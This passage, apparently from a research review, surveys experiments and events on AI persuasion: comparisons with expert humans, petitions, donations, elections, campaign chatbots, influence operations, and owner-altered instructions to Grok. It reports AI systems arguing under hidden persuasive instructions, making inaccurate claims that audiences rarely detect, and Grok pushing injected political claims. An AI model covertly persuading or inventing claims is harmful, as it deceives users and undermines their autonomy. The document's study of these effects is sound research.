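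People's ratings of their partners support this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while its scores for being understanding and enjoyable fell by only 6 or 7.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported increase from coaching implies the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a restricted AI that made 12. Skilled people seem to persuade more with each claim, while the AI compensates by making more claims.

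The chat software also put the humans at a disadvantage by preventing them from pasting in text or starting to type while the other person was writing. The researchers set these limits to stop them using AI-written answers, but a real campaign could give its staff prepared replies to common objections. With good replies, a human team would probably lose by less.

### Inaccurate claims

People in these experiments mostly did not notice when a persuader made inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A persuader who wins by making many claims therefore has a reason to make some up.

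Measurement error may partly explain the missing correlation, because an automated system checked the claims and its mistakes would make any real correlation look weaker. The experiments also didn't randomise accuracy, so they can't show what would happen if the same persuader told more lies. Still, only a large measurement error would hide a strong ability to spot falsehoods.

Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A careful sender can therefore choose an accurate model, but audience complaints are unlikely to reveal an inaccurate one. The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude had ten rounds with the same partner, on questions with definite answers. Someone who hears one argument about immigration policy rarely gets a comparable chance to find out that it was wrong.

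### Donations

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a control chatbot, or one of 18 professional canvassers, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what individual donations achieve.

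Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points relative to the canvassers, and those who gave donated more on average. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p, so the estimate that the AI's effect was "more than 3x" as large is rough, but the 14.7p difference between the two is well established.

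It is less clear that the AI would beat these canvassers at their usual work, which they presumably do mostly by speaking. A friendly voice or face may matter more when someone asks for money than when they argue about policy.

### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on political behaviour with 14,779 British adults. Frontier models talked to them for about seven minutes about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The models were instructed to get a signature without revealing that aim. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and submitted the form.

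Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Donations to the organisation behind the petition rose by only 8p in the first experiment, where bonuses ranged from 50p to £4. The second experiment used newer models but also changed the prompts and some of the petitions, so the larger effect doesn't prove that newer models are more persuasive.

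The researchers also correlated the effects on support for the petition with the effects on signing it. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These correlations are very uncertain. With so few points, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment, and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The better evidence is what happened when the researchers told models to give people information about the issue. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but did no better on signing. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures:

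| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies available, model chooses | 23.7 pp |
| Helping people plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Even the worst strategy worked well, and the best one's lead may be partly due to chance. A sender who wants signatures therefore has less to gain from finding the best strategy than from getting people to have the conversation.

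One explanation is that the attitude changes and the extra signatures come from different people. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already opposes factory farming doesn't need more facts about it, but may need a prompt to sign. So a charity that chooses an appeal by asking readers whether they now agree with the cause could easily choose the wrong one for raising money.

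### Elections

Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with chatbots that argued for a candidate (*Nature*, December 2025). According to The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Supporters of the opposing side in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters as common.

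The American effect was probably smaller because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. Both figures describe people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate, so their views could shift further. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots also strengthened the views of people who already favoured the candidate, though by less.

These shifts are in opinions of candidates, which can change a lot without changing a vote. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The researchers did not check how participants voted.

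In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that here too, supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 rhetorical strategies. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. The petition results suggest caution about the finding on calls to vote, because such calls are meant to get supporters to the polls, and ratings of candidates wouldn't measure that effect.

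Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries claims supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. A campaign could unintentionally spread falsehoods because of what its model had learned.

Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them more guarded, so a hidden attempt might work better. But they had also agreed to listen, which many voters would not do, so the effect might be smaller outside the study.

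### Telephone calls

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text. An exception is an experiment by Ethan Busby and colleagues in which AI systems telephoned about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. In *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive*, Dolan (2026) reports that participants first answered three questions about government spending on defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. The researchers combined the three answers on each subject into an attitude score and randomly chose which subject each call would cover.

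The Russian newspaper *Vek* (2026) adds that GPT-4o generated the words, which were spoken in 14 synthetic voices. In calls of two to three minutes, the AI asked for the person's opinion and then argued for the opposite. On average, people's opinions shifted towards the AI's position. The shift was larger on defence than on aid to the poor, and larger among women than men.

Part of that movement may have happened without the arguments, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. An AI that always argues against the first answer will seem to have caused this change. Separating the effect of the arguments from this tendency would require a comparison group that had no persuasive call.

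The comparison between voices avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the voices at random. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall. *The Sound of Persuasion*, an earlier summary by the research team, reports "important penalties" for female voices used to argue positions at odds with gender stereotypes. *Vek* describes the penalty in the published article as small and exploratory, so a campaign shouldn't choose its voices on that basis.

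### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the expert comparisons. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people (roughly 69%) rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Effect on opinions among people who returned | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (not significant) |

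At follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, and it was still 1.5 percentage points larger than the humans' effect. The team hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but dropout is unlikely to explain the difference, because people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

Other studies suggest that most of the loss happens early. In the British experiments, the effect of conversations with GPT-4o fell by about 60% within a month, and the effect in the American election experiment fell by about two-thirds, according to News Central TV. If the effect fell by 60% every month, an initial 12.9 pp would shrink to 0.13 pp after five months. The measured effect was 1.9 pp, so a small part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

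The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. When participants received another £1 bonus, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. A charity could still profit from donations made on the day, but it would have to ask again to get more. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate, or whether people would tire of them as the quiz takers seem to have done.

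### What the numbers measure

Several of these results are in percentage points, but the points measure different things. An effect of 12.8 pp on signing means about 13 extra signatures for every 100 people. An effect of 12.9 pp on agreement could mean everybody moved by about 13 points, or a quarter moved by about 52 and the rest not at all. An effect of 21.3 pp of a £1 bonus is about 21p per person.

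The participants took real actions, but these required little of them. Signing took a minute or two, and the donation came out of money that participants had only just received. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easier than setting up a monthly payment of £20, and no experiment here measured a commitment that large.

Payment also kept people in the conversation. Participants in the expert comparisons earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation about Save the Children cost about £2 in wages and raised an extra 21p. A charity would lose money this way, so it needs people who will talk to its chatbot unpaid, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than people who sign up for surveys.

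The paid participants may have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. A control group corrects for the politeness that everyone shows, but not for the extra politeness of participants who guessed the purpose of the study. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect on attitudes, since few people would keep up the pretence until the follow-up ten months later. It is harder to rule out for the petitions and donations, because participants decided minutes after an AI had urged them to sign or give.

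The fact that participants were paid matters most for predicting effects outside these experiments. The experiments estimate how much a conversation changes people who take part in it and engage with it, but an app or a campaign can't guarantee that people will do either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports far smaller effects from a field experiment that inserted persuasion into conversations about other topics.

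## Reach and attention outside experiments

Outside experiments, a sender's total influence depends on how many people pay attention as well as on how much each conversation changes them.

### The reach calculation

The number of people a sender changes is roughly

$$\text{people changed} = N \times e \times p \times d$$

N is the number of people the sender contacts, and e, the campaign's reach, is the share of them who receive the message and attend to it. Among those people, p is the share whose choice changes, and d is the share of those changes that last until they matter, for example until election day.

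*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. At that rate, if a campaign texted a million voters and had a chatbot answer those who replied, 17,000 people would reply. In the Canadian and Polish chatbot experiments, about one in ten participants reported a new voting intention. If the same share of those who replied changed their choice, that would be 1,700 people, or 0.17% of those contacted. At the American rate of one in 25, it would be 680. These figures don't account for decay. If 14% of the effect lasted, as in the comparisons with expert persuaders, the 1,700 would shrink to about 240.

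Because the factors multiply, doubling the reply rate (e) helps as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness (p). The reply rate could also, in principle, rise almost 60-fold, while persuasiveness could rise at most tenfold, from 10% to 100%.

However, a campaign can't safely take its value of p from an experiment. If most of the people who reply already support the candidate, even a chatbot that is very good at changing opponents' minds will win few votes.

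A campaign with low reach can still be good value. If each text costs 3 cents, the million texts cost $30,000, or about $18 per changed vote. If the chatbot changes the votes of only one in 100 of the people who reply, each changed vote costs $176. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, language models cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a message.

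### An assistant that argued in passing

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested persuasion inside an assistant that people used for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Although participants were paid, 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000 of those invited.

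Participants used the assistant for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everybody.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

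The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or automation. In hidden instructions, they told the assistant to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted.

Conversations rarely gave the assistant an opening to mention UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. These changes raised the share to 60% by the end, among participants who were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. The assistant still mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

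| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (17 to 25) |

(SD stands for standard deviations, and positive numbers mean movement towards the side the AI argued.)

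Rarity accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something else accounts for the remaining factor of about five. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on the people who heard the argument because of their assignment.

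One likely cause is that the stealth arguments were so short. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. The effect probably also faded, because some of the stealth group had heard the argument weeks before the survey, while the overt group answered it straight after the conversation. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomise who had a late opening.

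It isn't clear whether more mentions would have helped. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard over twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they didn't change detectably more. However, the average effect was so small that a doubling could easily have gone undetected.

Some people noticed the persuasion. The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more intent on persuading them (by 0.13) than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that companies that try this risk losing customers. Their evidence is mixed, because the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks.

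### When the user raises the subject

An earlier test on the same platform had a very different result. For just over a week, the assistant gave some participants a favourable account of social media's effects on mental health whenever they brought up social media, and gave others a balanced one. The researchers paid everyone to discuss the subject but didn't tell them how the assistant had been instructed to respond.

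The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, no longer detectable, after about nine. This test was not preregistered and covered a different subject, so the comparison with UBI is loose. Still, it suggests that an assistant can influence people without revealing its aim, as long as they are already talking about the subject.

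The main experiment's design may also have made persuasion look easier in some ways and harder in others. It covered one issue, and people would probably be harder to move on abortion or a presidential candidate. The added news stories and payments created more openings for persuasion than normal use would. But the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained, and they neither trained the models to persuade nor gave them biased sources. A determined company could do both. It could also favour one political side across hundreds of subjects, which would give it far more openings but leave more evidence for outsiders to find. If it pushed a subject into unrelated conversations, as the chatbot Grok did with South African politics in 2025, users would soon notice.

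### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times what they spent in the 2024 election cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost heavily. Many viewers may not have known that AI was involved, because more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose it (Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

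According to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, the advertisements didn't sway voters, and Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. But nobody randomly assigned voters to see these advertisements, so we can't tell from the election what would have happened without them; the Republicans might have lost by the same margin or by slightly more.

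Spending on the known AI advertisements was also small, at less than 3% of the campaign's advertising total. That total had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

The failure of AI-made videos is poor evidence about chatbots. A video advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, however it was made, and a campaign that uses AI to make one hasn't necessarily tested whether it persuades anyone. AI may even make an advertisement less appealing. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes research in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made advertisements.

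### Chatbots that text voters

Text-message chatbots are closer to what the experiments tested. In most cases a person writes the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations in a day using material the campaign has approved. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one of these systems even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

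The two available sets of figures differ quite a lot:

| | Voters who reply | Those who keep going | Long conversations per million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 10–20% stay for an hour or more | 1,700–3,400 |
| Vector Political, a vendor | 5–10% | 10–20% exchange ten or more texts | 5,000–20,000 |

Vector's figures come from NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The company also said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. That could fit its higher reply rate if it texted each voter several times or didn't count every reply as a conversation. Vector has an interest in reporting high numbers because it is the seller.

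These figures make the 1,700 changed voters in the first calculation look optimistic, because someone who texts back "stop" counts as a reply but won't have a persuasive conversation. If the chatbot changes the minds of one in ten people who stay for an hour, and of nobody else, it changes 170 to 340 minds per million people contacted. The true figure could be higher, since an hour of texting can include long gaps and a shorter exchange might also work.

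Neither set of figures measures persuasion. Vendors told NPR that their clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods, so even a campaign that has run a randomised test might not publish the result.

The chatbots can help a campaign without persuading anyone, because they record which issues voters care about and the campaign can use this information in later messages. They also compete for the attention of people who are tired of campaign texts. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she got up to five political messages a day and was "super, super annoyed".

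### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt, often by a foreign government, to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its organisers can ignore the rules on honesty and disclosure that restrain campaigns, so one might expect them to use AI persuasion most aggressively.

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that in the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. In the reach calculation, e was close to zero, so it hardly mattered how persuasive the posts were.

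That report is weak evidence about the present because the models it covers were much older than those that beat expert persuaders in 2026. The operations also posted messages in public instead of holding long conversations with individuals.

OpenAI's reports also have a selection problem, because the company can report only the operations it catches on its own service. Suppose there are ten clumsy operations and ten skilled ones, and investigators catch 80% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilled ones. They will report eight clumsy operations and one skilled one, although half of all operations are skilled. An operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers won't appear in OpenAI's records.

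Tadepalli also cites the Midas Project, which found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

Tadepalli uses this evidence to argue that if AI is better at persuasion than any human, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli finds none in elections or on social media, and concludes that the experiments measure persuasion under unusually easy conditions. Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source.

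The UBI experiment supports the claim about attention. It drew its stealth and overt groups at random from the same volunteers, so the tenfold gap between them can't come from volunteers having weaker beliefs than other people. The groups differed in how the argument reached them. Simon also thinks that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

The part about elections is much weaker. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had worked, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they paid for most of the AI advertisements. Instead, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

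Polls are too imprecise for this test. If the 1,700 changed voters from the first calculation all switched from one candidate to the other in a state where four million people vote, the margin would move by 3,400 votes, or 0.085 percentage points. A four-point polling error is almost 50 times as large. Other things that affect the polls, such as which party's supporters answer them, would hide an effect of that size.

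The timing is also a problem. Campaigns had spent at least $137 million on AI advertisements by mid-October (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Any voters those advertisements had won over would have told pollsters their new preference in late October, so the final polls would already have included the effect.

The midterm results make a very large effect unlikely. If AI messages had moved most of the electorate by anything like the 13 points seen in conversation experiments, the side that used them most would probably not have done so badly. But they can't distinguish no effect from one of a few thousand votes, which could still decide a close race.

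Successful covert influence would also be hard to detect, because someone whose opinion has shifted after talking to a chatbot may think they worked it out themselves. This is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that such influence exists. The stealth experiment shows that even a persuader with control of the whole assistant can struggle.

Tadepalli's argument also leaves out commercial persuasion and platforms that manipulate their recommendations. In Meta's live test, AI-written advertising text raised the click rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which would be two million extra clicks over a billion views. The effect per view is tiny, but Meta already had an audience on Facebook.

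### Where people already pay attention

Assistants have the same advantage when users ask them about politics. Survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations turned on and off.

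With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary and measure the answers, not their effect on votes. A slant towards what people already believe would mostly reinforce their views. McQue (2026) is more critical in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reporting that chatbots have given wrong voting information and recommended candidates.

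But people rarely ask for such advice. In an analysis by Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. On a service with 100 million American conversations a week, those rates would mean 510,000 conversations about elections or voting and 10,000 requests for a recommendation. Many of these users may be politically engaged and have firm views, but those who request a recommendation are at least seeking advice.

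Campaigns have noticed this audience. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that supports new candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a tool for this work, so the claim needs independent testing. If the claim is right, a candidate could reach voters through the chatbot answers voters ask for, without texting them.

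People use companion apps for friendship or romance, often every day, so these apps also have the user's attention from the start. A political argument would be as hard to bring up there as it was in the UBI experiment, but an appeal to keep subscribing would be easier, because the conversation is already about the user's relationship with the app.

Feeds such as Facebook's reach people without a conversation. A change in the ranking affects everyone who opens the app, though each person may look at a post for only a second or two.

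Sales chats have the most favourable conditions for persuasion. The customer has raised the subject, wants a recommendation and may buy within minutes, so the effect doesn't need to last long. If 50,000 shoppers ask a shop's chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy, and it steers one in ten to a different model, it changes 5,000 purchases. That is about three times the number of people the campaign influenced by texting a million voters, even on the optimistic assumptions.

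## How persuasion technology could concentrate influence

Persuasion technology could widen existing differences in influence, because a sender with a large audience gains more from a better message than one with a small audience. But it also makes skilled persuasion cheaper, which could help small groups catch up. Which effect is stronger depends on the source of a sender's advantage, which may be better models, more money, the ability to run many experiments, more behavioural data, or control of the channel that carries its messages.

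### Advantages that rivals can and can't copy

Good models are probably the easiest of these to get. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models of different sizes, partly over fears that whoever controlled the largest ones would gain a big persuasive advantage. But post-training could matter more than size. A reward model made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

Newer comparisons also suggest modest gaps between models. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* separately tested its assistant's two models in single conversations about universal basic income. Claude Sonnet 5 moved attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, by 0.56. Claude was therefore about 1.5 times as persuasive, although both estimates are imprecise. Claude models also tended to be the most persuasive in *Benchmarking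 Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which compared them with models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

No country has a clear lead either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that three American models reversed an attitude in 83% to 99% of attempts, and three Chinese models did so in 82% to 97%. Rates this close to 100% can hide real differences, but the average shifts in attitude overlapped too. Two American models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the largest shifts of the six, and the third, GPT-5.2, produced the smallest.

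Audiences vary in size much more than models vary in persuasiveness. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If he is right, the owner of a popular feed or assistant has an advantage that a rival can't easily overcome with a more persuasive model.

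A campaign with more money can reach more people, which makes experiments more worthwhile. If an average advertisement wins one vote for every 10,000 people who see it, and a $50,000 test of ten versions finds one that wins 1.5 votes, the test gains more votes for a campaign with a larger audience.

| | Large campaign | Small campaign |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the advertisement | 4 million | 200,000 |
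| Votes won without testing | 400 | 20 |
| Votes won with testing | 600 | 30 |
| Cost of testing per extra vote | $250 | $5,000 |

Both campaigns can buy the same test, but each extra vote costs the small one 20 times as much. If both buy it, the large campaign's lead grows from 380 votes to 570. Hewitt and colleagues also conclude from their archive of campaign tests that experiments can "compound money's influence in elections", because the gains go mainly to campaigns that can afford to show the winning advertisements widely. Their simulations use realistic differences between advertisements, so the prediction is well supported, but nobody has observed the effect in actual election results.

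### The data loop

An advantage in reach could grow by itself. A sender that reaches more people collects more data on how people respond. This data improves its predictions, which may then help it reach even more people.

The first link, from reach to data, is well established. YouTube's model of its users trains on about a billion examples a day, and Meta built AdLlama's reward model from 7 million pairs of real advertisements. A company that runs tests for many campaigns can also accumulate their data. Swayable claims to have the largest dataset of high-quality message trials on American political opinion, because major Democratic and progressive campaigns have used its platform since at least 2018.

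Experiments also provide good evidence that data improve predictions. A small model trained on clicks picked winning headlines better than Claude Opus 5.5 did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* withholds most of its transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a persuasion model.

However, the benefit of more data shrinks as the sender grows. In the earlier example of testing advertisements, doubling the number of respondents per advertisement from 830 to 1,660 raises the correlation between measured and true effects from 0.50 to 0.63, while doubling it from 6,500 to 13,000 raises the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.92. Data also become less useful with age. A rival with a steady supply of new responses may therefore be able to catch up without matching a large sender's whole history of data.

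The third link, from better predictions to more reach, depends on the channel. Meta's delivery system favours advertisements that perform well, so an advertiser that predicts clicks better can get more views for its money. A political campaign gets no free airtime for changing minds, but it could buy airtime with the money from a better fundraising appeal. For an assistant, better predictions may even reduce reach, since people who received stealth arguments about UBI were less willing to keep using the assistant.

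Even if all three links hold, the loop doesn't have to run away. Let g be the extra reach that each additional unit of reach eventually brings through data and better predictions. If g is below 1, the rounds of growth add up to

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

times the original advantage. At g = 0.1, a 10% lead in reach grows to about 11%. At g = 0.5, it grows to 20%. The lead grows without limit only if g is at least 1. The studies above each cover one link and can't be combined into an estimate of g, so the runaway version of the loop is still an argument rather than a finding.

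### A contest between two campaigns

An advantage in persuasion matters only relative to what rivals do. Suppose candidate A's chatbot talks to 20% of voters and raises A's support among them by 3 percentage points. A's share of the total vote rises by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. If the voters it persuades would otherwise have chosen candidate B, B's share falls by the same amount and the margin moves by 1.2 points. In an election with a million votes, 6,000 people switch and the margin changes by 12,000 votes.

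When a campaign persuades an opponent's voter, the margin moves twice as far as the vote share because the opponent loses a vote and the campaign's candidate gains one, as Kalla and Broockman point out in their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network. Getting a supporter to the polls adds only one vote to the margin.

If both candidates have chatbots, the change in A's margin is

$$2\,(r_A p_A - r_B p_B)$$

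where r is the share of voters that each chatbot reaches and p is its effect on them.

| | A's vote share | A's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Only A has a chatbot | +0.6 pp | +1.2 pp |
| Both reach 20% of voters with an effect of 3 pp | 0 | 0 |
| B reaches only 5% of voters | +0.45 pp | +0.9 pp |
| B reaches 20%, but with an effect of 2 pp | +0.2 pp | +0.4 pp |

These figures are on the high side. At the 1.7% reply rate one midterm campaign got from its texts, even an unopposed chatbot with a 3-point effect would move the margin by only 0.1 points.

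The table also shows two ways for influence to become concentrated. In the third row, A wins because it can reach more people, as a better-funded campaign often can. The fourth row could occur even if both campaigns had the same budget and rented the same model, provided the model argued less well for B. If the model refused to argue for B at all, the first row would apply instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that the companies that supply persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every user had equal access.

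### Grok and the control of instructions

In May 2025, an employee at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the hidden instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Grok then began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk had also alleged and South Africa strongly denies. According to Newsday (2025), people had asked about topics such as baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. When a computer scientist shared a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied about attacks on white farmers.

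The answers had apparently stopped by the next day. xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke company policy. It began publishing Grok's instructions and promised to stop employees from changing them without review. xAI had also blamed an employee in February, when Grok was instructed to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

The episode shows that one person could change what a popular chatbot told the public, but not that the chatbot changed anyone's opinion. People noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place.

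Later changes were subtler and came from xAI's leadership. When Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, Musk promised to "fix" it by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). In July, after xAI had changed the instructions again, Grok's reply to one user was that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", according to Fortune (2025).

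The New York Times measured these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* reports that the May version declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. The July version, which was instructed to be "politically incorrect", answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

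By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData (2025)). The instruction to be politically incorrect also led Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI temporarily withdrew it. A model's owner can steer it quickly and cheaply with instructions, but can't control the results precisely.

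A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant. An outsider who tested only the business version would have missed the slant that the public was seeing.

### Political leanings in ordinary answers

A model can have a political leaning that nobody deliberately gave it. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how favourably models described a large set of political figures. It found that models reflect their creators' ideology to some extent, and that their positions can change with the language in which a question is asked.

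The most detailed measurements come from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They tested 43 models on questions that American voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices had already answered. On 46 questions from a voter survey, every model they scored fell on the Democratic side. Compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate on the main party divide, so the size of the leaning depends on whom the models are compared with.

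Much of the models' political leaning seems to come from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training and found that it moved them left by 1.0, 2.9 and 3.4 points, on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The sample is small, and the companies may not have intended the change, but the result suggests that they can shift a model's politics without altering the text it first learned from.

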